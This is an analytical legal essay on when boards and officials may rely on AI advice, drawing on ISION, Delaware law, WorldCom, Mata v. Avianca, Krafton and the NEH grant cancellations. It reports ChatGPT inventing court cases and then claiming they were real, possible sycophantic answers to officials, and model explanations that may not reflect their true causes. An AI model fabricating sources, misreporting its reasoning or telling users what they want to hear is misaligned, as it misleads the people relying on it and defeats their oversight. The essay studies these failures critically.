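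The opinion should normally be in writing, because people find it harder to judge the quality of a long talk than of a text. Strohn would make an exception when a decision is too urgent for a written opinion, provided the managers did not cause the urgency.

Rokas quotes the German scholar Gerald Spindler, who describes the check as a limited test of whether a layperson can understand the advice. Managers do not have to redo the legal analysis or find an error that only a specialist would see. Langenbucher expects more of directors. She says they must compare the advice with their own market knowledge, experience and possibly intuition, and "critically quiz the expert".

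These readings can lead to different results. Suppose a clear and consistent opinion assumes that a factory can double its output in a month, but a director who used to run the factory knows that it cannot. The director could accept the opinion if she only had to understand it, but not if she had to compare it with her experience. Langenbucher's reading seems better here, because it would be odd to let directors ignore what they know.

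In April 2015 the Federal Court of Justice confirmed, in a ruling that German lawyers call ISION II, that the check is not a legal review of the advice. Directors have to ask whether, judging by the content of the advice, the adviser had all the necessary information and used it. They also have to ask whether the adviser answered, without contradictions, every question that would occur to someone with no legal training, and whether the advice raises new questions.

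The 2015 ruling relaxed two other requirements. Directors need not have asked the adviser about the exact point that later caused trouble, as long as a non-expert would have understood the review to cover it. The court also defined independence as freedom from instructions about the result, which helps explain why an employee can qualify.

The 2015 questions can be applied to the benefits officer from the introduction, who signed an AI-drafted refusal about unexplained bank deposits. The draft refers to the claimant's bank statements and discusses the deposits, so the system seems to have had the relevant documents and used them. Almost anybody would also want to know whether the office had asked the claimant where the money came from. If the file shows that it had, and that she did not reply, the draft passes. But even careful reading would not have revealed the fraud marker that caused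 the refusal.

The plausibility check examines the content of advice, so it mainly tests whether the advice justifies its conclusion. This may be enough for a pure question of law. If a model's memo correctly shows that a company may not accept its own shares as payment, the board can rely on the argument even if something else in the prompt pushed the model towards that answer, because a lawyer can check the argument against the statute.

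When the law forbids certain reasons for a decision, a good justification is not enough. A bank may refuse a loan because of the applicant's debts but not because of her religion. An AI-written refusal that cites her debts could be plausible even if her religion caused the decision. To find out, the bank would have to compare the system's decisions on applicants who differ in religion but are otherwise similar, or look inside the model. The ISION check was designed for legal opinions and includes neither step.

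### Whether an AI system can be the expert

The wording of the American statutes suggests that they do not protect a director who relies on an AI's own explanation. Delaware's section 141(e) covers reliance on officers, employees, committees and "any other person", and an AI system is none of these. Section 309(b) of California's Corporations Code covers reliance on officers and employees, board committees, and "counsel, independent accountants or other persons". Even if a Californian judge stretched "persons" to include an AI system, the judge would still have to ask whether the director knew anything that made the reliance unwarranted.

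ISION uses the word *Berufsträger*, meaning a member of a profession such as law or auditing. This is a weaker obstacle because judges chose the wording and can adapt it without legislation.

A board that used a vendor's AI system would rarely succeed in arguing that it relied on the vendor, even though "person" in company law usually includes firms. The vendor's expertise is in building software, and it has formed no opinion on whether the board should, for example, buy a particular company.

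Directors have a better argument if they relied on people inside the company who validated the system. Section 141(e) protects reliance on reports from officers and employees, and Langenbucher reads it as requiring only good faith for these inside sources. Suppose a finance department uses an AI system to forecast a target company's sales. The staff test it on 40 past acquisitions, record the size of its errors, check the inputs for the present deal and give the board a report under the chief financial officer's name. The directors can rely on the chief financial officer, who had reasons to vouch for the forecast, even if it turns out to be wrong.

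But the person who passes information to the board has to check it first. Van Gorkom was an officer of Trans Union, yet the directors could not rely on his presentation because he passed on a price without knowing whether it had any basis. An employee who pastes a model's answer into a board paper without checking it is doing much the same thing, and putting the answer in a company document does not make it expert advice.

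Validation is also limited because tests on past cases show how often a system is right, not whether it is right this time. A measured error rate is very informative for an office that handles 50,000 similar claims a year, but a board deciding on a once-in-a-decade merger has few comparable cases to test on and needs someone to examine the particular forecast.

A board that cannot use section 141(e) can still defend itself under the ordinary duty of care, which Delaware courts apply leniently. According to the State of Delaware, the courts consider what information the directors reviewed, how much time they had, how critically they reviewed it and whether they sought expert advice. They typically find a breach only if the directors were grossly negligent. Directors who used an AI analysis as one source among several, questioned it and had someone check the important figures would probably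 meet this standard whether or not the software counts as an expert.

### Applying ISION to AI by analogy

If a German court did not require the adviser to be a *Berufsträger* (a member of a licensed profession), an AI system could meet some of the ISION conditions quite easily. It gives its advice in writing, and a saved conversation shows what the company disclosed. Proof that the system was qualified would have to come from tests on legal questions similar in kind and difficulty to the one the company asked.

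Whether an AI's opinion is independent would depend partly on the prompt. Under the 2015 definition, a board could ask "May we issue new shares in return for this claim?", since the question leaves the answer open. The prompt "Write an opinion confirming that we may" dictates the result, so the opinion would not be independent, just as it would not be if a manager gave the legal department the same instruction. Even a neutral question may not produce an independent opinion, because language models tend to agree with their users and earlier messages may have shown which answer the board wants.

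The plausibility check is the hardest requirement to apply to AI. Rokas questions whether it suits AI at all, because the "black-box" nature of algorithms prevents them from being explained in the conventional way. His own test is whether the reliance was reasonable, given the importance of the decision, whether the tool is of an explainable type and what the company did to reduce the risks. This test is flexible enough to be fair, but a director can't easily tell in advance how much checking will be enough.

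German scholars also disagree about whether boards may use black-box systems in their decisions at all. German law makes the management board responsible for running the company, and the board may delegate tasks but not that authority. Langenbucher cites Elena Dubovitskaya and Annika Buchholz for the view that a board which follows a system it cannot explain has handed its authority to an oracle. Others would allow AI to prepare a decision but not to make it. Langenbucher finds that distinction artificial, since a board that adopts a recommendation almost unchanged has arguably let the AI do both.

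She rejects a general ban, because boards have always acted on things they cannot explain. Few directors, for example, know how a search engine ranks its results. A board gives up its authority only if it commits to following the system whatever it recommends. Otherwise it has delegated part of the work, and the question is how closely a court should review the result.

Langenbucher proposes two scales for deciding how closely courts should review a board's decision. The first, trust, measures how much discretion the law gives the board on the subject, which is high for commercial strategy and low for obeying the law. The second, ownership, measures how far the decision is the board's own rather than somebody else's proposal. Courts should look least closely at a strategic decision that the directors largely worked out themselves, and most closely at a compliance decision that they adopted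 from a machine.

In one of her examples, a drug company's board considers investing in research because AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has produced a promising structure. The directors need to know how reliable such predictions are, what it would cost to double-check this one, and what they could lose if it is wrong, but they don't need to know how AlphaFold found it. The law leaves it to boards to weigh such risks.

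A bank that uses a black-box system to approve loans is in a different position. Even if the bank removes religion and sex from the data, the system may still infer them from first names or from what people do on Saturdays, and the bank may be unable to tell. The directors cannot defend this by saying they weighed the expected profit against the risk of a lawsuit, because the law does not let them take the risk of discriminating. Langenbucher would view an explainable model with a limited list of known inputs more favourably, since the bank can then see why one applicant was preferred to another.

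This is a convincing argument for treating AI-assisted decisions differently according to their subject. But a chatbot's stated reasons are not enough to make it "explainable" in the sense that her loan example needs. With a simple scoring model that has ten inputs, the bank can calculate how much each input contributed to the result, but it can't get that calculation from a language model's stated reason.

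Langenbucher's paper is about AI as a "prediction machine", which produces a statistical forecast and cannot discuss it as a colleague would, though she adds that a language model can seem to do so. Current models answer objections at length and often well, so a director can question one much as Langenbucher would have directors question a human expert. The answers can expose a weak argument or a missing document. They are less useful for finding out what caused the original recommendation, because the model can give an unfaithful account of the cause as easily in a follow-up answer as in its first explanation.

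### Judgment and paperwork

In *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, Montagnani and Passador (2026) conclude that courts should defer to directors' decisions only where AI tools "mediate, rather than substitute for, human judgment". Judges tolerate bad business decisions because they assume that the directors, however fallible, made those decisions themselves. Judges have less reason to defer if a system that the directors do not understand has effectively made the choice. Deferring in such cases would protect directors who had given up their role.

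They worry that the EU's AI Act, although it does not regulate boards directly, will encourage companies to document their oversight of AI without exercising much of it. They borrow the phrase "rituals of verification" from Michael Power's work on auditing. They do not want new duties for directors or the end of the business judgment rule.

The worry applies to the plausibility check too. German managers have good reason to document the check, since they must prove they carried it out, and boards are already receiving checklists that cover AI. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) suggests that boards ask whether they followed their AI governance principles and whether they critically reviewed the underlying assumptions, but a busy board could answer yes to both questions in a few seconds.

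Strohn addressed this before boards were using chatbots. He wants the record to be specific enough for a court to tell whether the managers seriously engaged with the problem or used the opinion to hide that they had not. "We reviewed the AI analysis and found it plausible" would not meet that standard. "We asked why the forecast assumed 8% growth when sales had fallen for two years, and the finance director replaced the figure with 2%" would at least show that somebody had read the analysis. It would also show that a person changed the result, which is good evidence that the system did not simply replace the board's judgment.

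As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether an AI system can be an expert under section 141(e), section 309(b) or ISION. The Krafton case in Delaware's Court of Chancery involved a chief executive who consulted ChatGPT, but it was a dispute over a purchase agreement. Until a court decides this, a board that wants the statutory protection should have a competent person examine the AI's work and report on it, and be able to name that person.

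## Warning signs: WorldCom, Mata v. Avianca and Krafton

Even a competent and fully informed adviser can be wrong, and a decision-maker who sees signs of a mistake has to look further. The banks that sold WorldCom's bonds trusted accounts that a leading audit firm had approved, although the figures looked quite different from those of rival companies. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer stood by court decisions from ChatGPT after he had failed to find one of them. Krafton's chief executive used ChatGPT to plan a takeover after a colleague had warned him about the legal risk.

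### WorldCom's audited accounts

WorldCom grew through acquisitions into one of the world's largest telecommunications companies. It sold about $5 billion of bonds in May 2000 and, according to Weil's *Worldcom And Beyond*, about $11.9 billion more a year later. In June 2002 it admitted misreporting billions of dollars of costs, and it filed for bankruptcy the next month. Investors sued the bonds' underwriters, the banks that had bought them from WorldCom to sell to the public.

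Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, underwriters are liable for false statements in the offering documents. They have a reliance defence for any part that rests on an expert's authority, such as audited accounts, if they can show that they did not believe the figures were false and had no reasonable ground to believe it. Reasonableness is judged by the standard of a prudent person managing their own property. WorldCom's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts for 1999 and 2000 without reservation, so the underwriting banks thought the defence protected them.

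The investors pointed to WorldCom's line costs, its biggest operating expense, which were largely what it paid other companies to use their networks. WorldCom published these costs as a percentage of revenue, and a lower percentage meant a more profitable business. Everyone in the market was competing hard on price. According to federal judge Cote's ruling in the case, *In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2004), WorldCom reported 43% for 1999, while the investors' expert calculated 46.8% for AT&T and 53.2% for Sprint, its two closest competitors.

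The gap may have had an innocent explanation. WorldCom attributed its falling ratio partly to savings from absorbing the companies it had bought. The banks also argued that the expert had miscalculated by including AT&T's and Sprint's spending on running their own lines, when WorldCom's figure covered only payments to others.

The banks had asked Cote to rule for them without a trial, which she could do only if the evidence left a jury nothing to decide. She refused because a jury could find the gap important enough that a prudent underwriter would have investigated it, even though an auditor had approved the figures. Whether something is a red flag depends on the circumstances, and the dispute over the expert's arithmetic was also a question of fact. The remaining banks settled in early 2005, so no jury decided these questions.

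She did reject several of the banks' legal arguments. The banks pointed out that the ratios were public and that nobody else had announced a suspicion of fraud. In her view, this did not excuse them from applying their own expertise, and they had described themselves as extremely knowledgeable about the industry. They also wanted a rule that only "clear and direct" notice of an accounting problem counts as a red flag, but she found no legal basis for it. She also rejected the idea that underwriters could ignore a whole category of information by calling it ordinary business news.

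The banks' argument that an audited figure can never be a red flag failed because the investors relied on information from outside the accounts. This matters for AI because an overseer who reads only the system's explanation has nothing to compare it with. Suppose a benefits manager learns that an AI system refuses 30% of claims from one housing estate and 10% from a similar estate nearby. Even if each refusal comes with sensible reasons, the difference could be a red flag, and an experienced manager would have less excuse for missing it than a new recruit.

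Consistency within WorldCom's accounts was weak evidence that they were accurate. In April 2001 its staff moved $771 million of the first quarter's line costs into an account for long-term investments, so that they no longer counted as expenses for January to March. This kept the first-quarter ratio "fairly consistent" with the previous quarter's. Anyone who compared the two quarters would have been reassured by stability that the managers had manufactured.

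### What to do after noticing a red flag

A red flag does not permanently rule out reliance. Cote discusses *Software Toolworks*, an earlier case in which underwriters found a memorandum showing that a company had backdated a sales contract to count the revenue in an earlier year. They demanded an explanation from the auditor, insisted on written confirmation of particular contracts, and asked other accounting firms whether the auditor's method was correct. The appeals court held that their investigation was reasonable, but added that the underwriters could not have relied on the audit if they had found the memorandum and done nothing more.

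The other accounting firms matter most because they had no part in the original audit. An auditor who had made a mistake, or was hiding something, could have given a reassuring explanation.

She also relies on *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968), in which underwriters asked a company's managers sensible questions and received satisfactory answers. The underwriters lost because they made almost no attempt to check those answers against the company's records. The judge thought it made no difference that they believed the managers were truthful. Investors gain nothing from an underwriter that only repeats what the company says.

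*BarChris* was about parts of the offering documents that no expert had certified, which underwriters must investigate even without a red flag. Cote held that under this stricter rule, underwriters who fail to investigate cannot excuse themselves by arguing that they would not have uncovered the fraud anyway. An underwriter who investigates reasonably and finds nothing does have a defence. If a court applied the same rule to the benefits officer from the introduction, who signed a refusal without knowing that a fraud marker had caused it, the officer could not simply argue that checking the bank statements would have been useless, and would be in a better position after checking them and finding nothing.

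### *Mata v. Avianca*: what happened

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the case because Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that covers injuries on international flights. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that bankruptcy proceedings had paused the time limit for suing.

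Schwartz usually worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and took to be a powerful search engine. Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes the prompts. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. In later prompts he asked for supporting cases, and the chatbot "complied by making them up".

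The firm filed its argument on March 1. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it. LoDuca had read it for style and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases it cited.

Schwartz searched for the full text of one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it. His testimony is unclear about whether he did this before March 1 or later, but he had certainly done so by the time of the firm's next submission about the cases. He testified that he had thought the decision might be unpublished or hard to access, and that it had never occurred to him that ChatGPT could invent one.

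On March 15, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven of them. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. On April 11 and 12, the judge ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz gathered from these orders that the court had also searched for the cases and found nothing.

On April 25 the firm submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written, with a sworn statement by LoDuca that another case, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, could not be found. The *Varghese* excerpt began as a claim over the death of George Varghese, then became a claim by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had refused to let board an overbooked flight. Castel called the excerpt's legal analysis "gibberish" and noted that anyone who read the opening would have seen that something was wrong.

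On May 4, the judge then ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be punished. Schwartz did not admit until May 25 that the cases came from ChatGPT. He attached screenshots in which he asked whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. ChatGPT answered that the cases were real and that he could find them in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases.

Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of ChatGPT's assurance. In May he wrote that ChatGPT had supplied its legal source and assured him that its content was reliable. This suggested that he had asked the chatbot, believed its answer and gone ahead, which is how people often tell the story. In June he said that he had asked only after the May 4 order, when he already strongly suspected that the case was fake, and that the answer had confirmed his suspicion because it contradicted both the court and Avianca's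 lawyers. Castel did not find that Schwartz had relied on the assurance at any point, and he treated the conflicting accounts as evidence of bad faith.

### Conscious avoidance

Because the judge had raised the question of punishment without a request from Avianca, the law required him to find actual bad faith, and poor research was not enough. He found it partly through the doctrine of conscious avoidance, which lets a court treat people as knowing a fact if they were aware of a high probability that it was true and deliberately avoided confirming it. The doctrine does not cover people who actually believed the opposite, or who were merely "negligent, foolish or mistaken".

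Schwartz met this test because he had failed to find *Varghese*, knew that *Zicherman* was missing too, and still helped to present the cases as genuine. LoDuca met it because he did not read Avianca's brief when it arrived and, even after the court's orders, did not read what it said about the missing cases. The judge also held that signing the March 1 filing without any inquiry was bad faith, and found that LoDuca had lied about being on vacation to get more time.

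The lawyers cited *Braun v. Zhiguo Fu* (2015), in which a court declined to punish a junior lawyer whose complaint wrongly stated that the client owned shares in a company. That lawyer had relied on the client's signed confirmation, a partner's conversations with the client, and the firm's files. Castel distinguished the case because nothing in it suggested that the junior lawyer had reason to suspect a falsehood. Their opponent's brief and two court orders had given Schwartz and LoDuca such a reason.

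The judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them and to write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT named as the author of a fake opinion. Ignoring the warnings did more damage than Schwartz's decision to try ChatGPT. The judge wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had owned up soon after Avianca's brief or his own orders.

### A source's word for itself is not a second source

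Whether or not Schwartz believed it, ChatGPT's assurance that *Varghese* existed was poor evidence. Evidence helps to decide between two possibilities only if it is more likely under one than the other, and a chatbot that had just invented a case, including its judges and docket number, might well also say that the case was real.

The chatbot's answer could be very weak evidence, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a lawyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a case is fake, and the chatbot would call it real 95% of the time if it were genuine and 90% of the time if it were fake. If the chatbot calls the case real, the chance that it is fake falls only to 0.90 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 49%. If the lawyer instead searches a database that contains 99% of genuine cases and no fake ones, and finds nothing, the chance that the case is fake rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.01), or about 99%.

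Asking a model to check its own work can be useful because it may notice a mistake, and a "no" from ChatGPT would have been a strong warning. Current systems can also search the web and provide links, but the second source is then the decision on the court's website, which the lawyer still has to open.

An overseer who asks a system "Did you base this refusal on anything else?" has the same problem. The overseer would learn more by running the claim again without the fraud marker, because the result depends on whether the marker affected the refusal, just as the result of the database search depends on whether the cases exist.

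Courts have become less patient with invented citations since 2023. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not deterring lawyers, so she publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief full of fabricated quotations. He had used ChatGPT to improve his draft and checked the result for errors with other AI tools, but had not read it himself before filing. Those tools were a second source of a kind, but nobody had compared the quotations with the actual decisions. The problem has continued in 2026, when the Tax Court dealt with invented citations in *Clinco*.

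### *Krafton*: a plan from ChatGPT and a warning from a colleague

Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million. It agreed to pay the sellers up to $250 million more, depending on the studio's later revenue. The studio's two founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its chief executive, Ted Gill, would keep control of its operations, including when to launch games. Krafton could dismiss them only for specified kinds of serious misconduct.

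By May 2025 the studio was preparing to release *Subnautica 2*, the sequel to its most successful game. Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, up to the $250 million limit. Its finance team predicted a payment of $191.8 million in the base scenario. Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, had led the acquisition and feared that paying would make him look like a "pushover".

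Several of Kim's colleagues had doubts about his efforts to avoid the payment, as shown by messages that Will, the Delaware judge, quotes in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026). Maria Park, the head of corporate development, told Kim that the game was not in such bad shape, which could matter in a lawsuit. On June 2 she warned him that Krafton would probably still owe the money even if it dismissed the three executives for misconduct, and that it might face a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. Another employee told a colleague that people seemed to be looking for excuses not to pay.

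Kim then consulted ChatGPT. Its answer, that the payment would be "difficult to cancel", broadly matched Park's view. Kim complained to Park that the contract left Krafton to be "dragged around", but did not give up. At ChatGPT's suggestion, he set up a task force called Project X to negotiate a cheaper deal or take over the studio. He later got a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario" from the chatbot. The strategy included locking the studio out of Steam (the online store where it sold its games), presenting the dispute to fans as one about quality, and preparing material for a legal defence.

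Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. On July 1 it dismissed Cleveland, McGuire and Gill, saying they intended to release the game too early. In court it dropped that reason and accused them of hiding the founders' reduced roles and downloading company data. Will found that Krafton had known about and accepted the reduced roles. The downloads were wrong, but the three had made them to protect the studio's work, not to deceive anyone. She ruled in March 2026 that Krafton had broken the contract, reinstated Gill, and extended the period for earning the extra payment by 258 days. She left any damages for a second phase of the case.

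The sellers' representative sued Krafton for breach of contract, so the main question was whether the company had grounds to dismiss the executives and take control. Nobody asked the court to decide whether Kim could reasonably rely on ChatGPT, and bad advice does not excuse a breach of contract. Delaware's section 141(e), which protects directors who rely on experts, did not apply to a claim against the buyer under the purchase agreement.

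A reliance defence would still have been weak on these facts. Park, who knew the deal, warned about the very step Kim was considering, and ChatGPT's first answer contained a similar warning. The part of the later strategy that Will quotes lists tactics and recommends seeking outside advice, but does not conclude that the contract allowed those tactics. Kim could therefore hardly have said that ChatGPT had told him the takeover was lawful.

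The order of events matters too. A manager who gets a discouraging answer and then asks the same system how to go ahead anyway is no longer asking whether to do it. Models are good at following instructions, so the second answer may be detailed and confident even though nothing has changed since the first. Anyone who later reads only the plan would not know that the first answer was discouraging.

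In this case the court learned of the earlier answer because Kim had described it in a message to Park. Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT conversations, including the one about cancelling the payment. The law firm Sidley warns in *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* that executives' prompts may become evidence and may not be privileged if they do not involve a lawyer's advice. A saved conversation can therefore hurt overseers as well as help them, because it can prove they were warned.

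### Specific and general warnings

Schwartz and Kim each had a specific warning, because Schwartz could not find a particular case and Kim's colleague objected to a particular plan. Most overseers of AI systems will have only a general warning, such as an on-screen notice that the system can make mistakes. If a general warning ruled out reliance, nobody could rely on AI, or on human experts, who also make mistakes.

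*WorldCom* offers some support for treating a general reason for distrust differently. Bernard Ebbers, the company's chief executive, had borrowed heavily against his WorldCom shares and faced ruin if their price fell, which gave him a motive to inflate the company's figures. The banks knew more about his finances than the public did, and should have understood that he could influence the accounts. Cote nevertheless held that his finances were not a red flag about the audited figures, because the banks had no reason to think he would use his position to commit fraud.

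The banks needed to investigate the unaudited quarterly figures even if they had seen no red flag. They had "comfort letters" in which the auditor, Andersen, reported that a limited review had found no need for major corrections. Andersen also stated that it had not audited the figures and could give no opinion on them. Cote held that the letters were important evidence of a reasonable investigation but could not establish one on their own.

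Andersen's worksheet for its review of the first quarter of 2000 shows why. The eleven-page form had boxes for marking each task as done or not applicable. For some tasks, somebody had ticked both boxes. The entry for reading the company's draft quarterly report was blank.

An AI explanation seems closer to the unaudited figures than to the audited ones, because usually no independent expert has examined the particular output and the provider warns users that it may be wrong. On this analogy, an overseer could use the output despite the general warning, but would have to make some checks even if nothing looked wrong. The banks objected that such a duty would force them to hire accountants to repeat the auditor's work. The judge replied that many kinds of investigation fall between accepting a letter and redoing an audit. The benefits officer could likewise check the main facts in a refusal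 against the file without reassessing the whole claim.

The rule for lawyers in *Mata* is similar. Anyone who signs a court filing must first make an inquiry that is reasonable in the circumstances, whichever tool they used. Castel saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool, but he counted LoDuca's general knowledge against him. LoDuca knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law and that the firm's research tools were limited, which made LoDuca's failure to check anything worse. Knowing that a source is weak on the kind of question at hand is more serious than knowing that every source sometimes errs.

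General knowledge that an AI system makes mistakes is less likely to amount to conscious avoidance, which requires awareness of a high probability of error. An officer who knows that the system gets 2% of refusals wrong also knows that any one refusal is probably right. But a manager who approves 500 of these refusals should expect about ten mistakes, and could not honestly claim to believe there were none. Neither *WorldCom* nor *Mata* settles whether a court would hold that manager responsible for a mistake in one particular file. Regular sample checks would strengthen the manager's position.

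The two kinds of warning also affect different conditions of the reliance defence. General evidence of errors is mainly about competence, so good test results on similar cases can rebut it. But if an officer receives a specific warning, such as a claimant's letter saying that the fraud marker on her address belongs to a previous tenant, the officer has to look into it however well the system has performed on other claims.

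## The cancelled humanities grants: officials who adopted ChatGPT's reasons

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants for books, archives, museums and research. For hundreds of them, the reason on file was a sentence ChatGPT had written. Grant holders sued, and the government's lawyers argued, among other things, that ChatGPT was responsible for any unlawful sorting of the grants. A federal judge in New York rejected that argument on May 7, 2026, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

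Like the benefits officer from the introduction, the officials acted on an AI's short reason for a decision against someone. But they had also written the question they put to ChatGPT, and agency staff had already reached a different view of every grant the officials asked about.

### How the officials chose the grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that Congress created in 1965. Applications for its grants normally go through panels of expert reviewers, agency staff, an advisory council and then the agency's chair. Cancelling a grant was very rare. Judge McMahon (2026) writes in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* that a senior official with about 20 years at the agency could remember only "a couple" of cases, and the ones he described involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

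In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects. NEH staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021 high, medium or low for DEI and the other subjects, or "N/A" if none applied.

On March 12, the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team in the Executive Office of the President. Neither Fox nor Cavanaugh had worked in government before. Staff had rated 1,162 grants "N/A", according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026). Fox took these grants and looked for more that he could cancel.

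Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each project from the agency's spreadsheet, but not the application or the reviewers' comments. Cavanaugh testified that neither he nor Fox had looked at applications or project websites. With each description, Fox asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to respond factually in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation.

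He did not define DEI, and testified that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. The American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) points out that the president's orders had not defined it either. The words "at all" made the question very broad. The acting chair said the staff ratings measured whether a grant *promoted* DEI, so a history of a segregated school could reasonably get "N/A" from the staff and "Yes" from ChatGPT.

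Fox copied ChatGPT's answers word for word into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale". For grants that staff had flagged themselves, the column contained only a note that the agency had identified DEI involvement. The combined list contained 1,057 "DEI" grants, including those flagged by staff.

The two men then reviewed about 400 more grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged, and treated each as wasteful unless it fitted the new administration's priorities. They spared only about 40 grants from the Biden years, so a "No" from ChatGPT gave a project little protection. Because they followed ChatGPT's judgment mainly when it supported cancellation, it is hard for them to claim that they relied on it.

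Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, received the spreadsheet without knowing that ChatGPT had written the reasons. On April 1 he asked Fox to keep any grant whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Fox then sent the termination notices under McDonald's name, from an email account outside the agency's official system.

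The notices contained standard wording about the agency's priorities and none of ChatGPT's reasons, which emerged only because of the lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its record of the decision, with nothing about AI in them. After McMahon ordered it to add what was missing, it produced about 3,700 more. A benefits claimant who gets a standard refusal letter would likewise be unable to challenge reasons that the letter left out.

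### The reasons beside the projects

All three of these grants ended up with a "Yes".

| Project | What the grant was for | ChatGPT's reason |
|---|---|---|
| *How the City Became Plastic* | A history of how the plastics industry persuaded or pressed American cities to change their building and waste rules | It "highlights how the plastics industry influenced municipal government officials to favor plastics" |
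| Van Ostrande-Radliff House | Restoring the oldest surviving building in Albany, New York | "preserving and celebrating the historic architecture and culture of Dutch colonial period" |
| Documentary on the Colfax Massacre | A film about the worst anti-Black violence of the period after the Civil War | It "explores a historical event that significantly impacted Black civil rights" |

The answer about plastics describes the project fairly well but doesn't connect it to diversity, equity or inclusion, which a reader without a history degree could notice. The answer also broke the prompt's instructions by running to about 180 characters and by opening the explanation after the "Yes" with "This description", a phrase that, according to the American Council of Learned Societies, Fox had told ChatGPT not to use. A quick look would have shown that the tool was not reliably doing what he asked.

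In other cases ChatGPT's answer seems to have been based on a single word. A whaling museum wanted money for an "inclusive" exhibition around a full-size whale skeleton, and ChatGPT's answer was that an inclusive experience was in line with DEI principles. Another project aimed to digitise old books with paper flaps so that online readers could still lift the flaps. ChatGPT described this as promoting "inclusivity in digitization efforts". When McDonald was shown that reason while giving evidence, he said it "mischaracterizes the grant".

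These reasons would fail the German plausibility check. McDonald had spotted the problem in April 2025 without knowing that an AI was involved. He read the column as a set of reasons and saw that some did not support the conclusion.

The reasoning in the Colfax case is harder to fault. It describes the film accurately, and many people would agree that a film about Black civil rights is related to DEI. But it also suggests that the film lost its grant because of the race of the people it was about. McMahon found hundreds of cases in which, in her view, the stated reason showed that ChatGPT had answered "Yes" solely because a project concerned a particular race, sex or other protected trait.

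That finding treats ChatGPT's reasons as faithful explanations, but ChatGPT might have answered "Yes" to the Colfax film for some other reason. That possibility made little difference here because Fox adopted the stated reason as his own. Asked why the film counted as DEI, he replied, "It's focused on a singular race."

McMahon had better evidence of what influenced ChatGPT in a pair of projects about war veterans. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese Americans who had served in the US armed forces. It answered "No" for a project that offered war literature to veterans and serving soldiers and, in separate forums, to people in West Texas, on the grounds that the project "focuses on veterans". She concluded that the difference was the veterans' ethnicity.

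The two descriptions differed in other ways, so comparing them was not a controlled test. Anyone with access to the model could have run one by replacing "Chinese American" with "Texan" in the first description and asking again. Repeating this with a few dozen projects would have shown the officials whether their tool was sorting grants by ethnicity. Fox testified that he had done nothing to ensure that ChatGPT's definition of DEI would not discriminate by race. When the lawyers asked him the same about sex, he answered, "It didn't matter. We didn't need to."

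### Whether ChatGPT was trying to please

McMahon thought it "would hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from the officials' repeated requests that they were looking for grounds to cancel grants, and had supplied reasons to satisfy them. She raised this as a possibility, citing how little reasoning many of the answers contained, and her ruling does not depend on it.

The suspicion is reasonable, since experiments have found that models sometimes give the answer a user seems to want. But the prompt was more neutral than the officials' aims. It asked for a factual answer and allowed a "No", which ChatGPT sometimes gave. The repetition could have influenced the answers only if earlier requests were in the model's context, for example because Fox had sent many descriptions in one conversation.

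The breadth of the question may explain much of the result. Most humanities projects are about some group of people or their culture, so a literal-minded reader could say that nearly all of them relate to diversity. McMahon similarly observed that general references to "history", "culture" or "identity" often led to a "Yes".

To separate these explanations, someone could give the model the same descriptions in separate conversations and ask what each project is mainly about. If it never mentioned diversity when describing the plastics project, the original question probably prompted the answer. To test whether repetition mattered, they could ask Fox's exact question about the same project once in a new conversation and once after a hundred similar requests.

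Fox's purpose would be a problem for a reliance defence, whatever the model was doing. He testified that he used ChatGPT "to highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI, and that the review was meant to find additional grants to terminate. He gave it only grants that the staff had already cleared, so its answers could add grants to the DEI list but never remove any. The prompt met the German test of independence because it did not dictate the answer, but the procedure was designed to find reasons for adding grants to the list.

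### Who owns the classification

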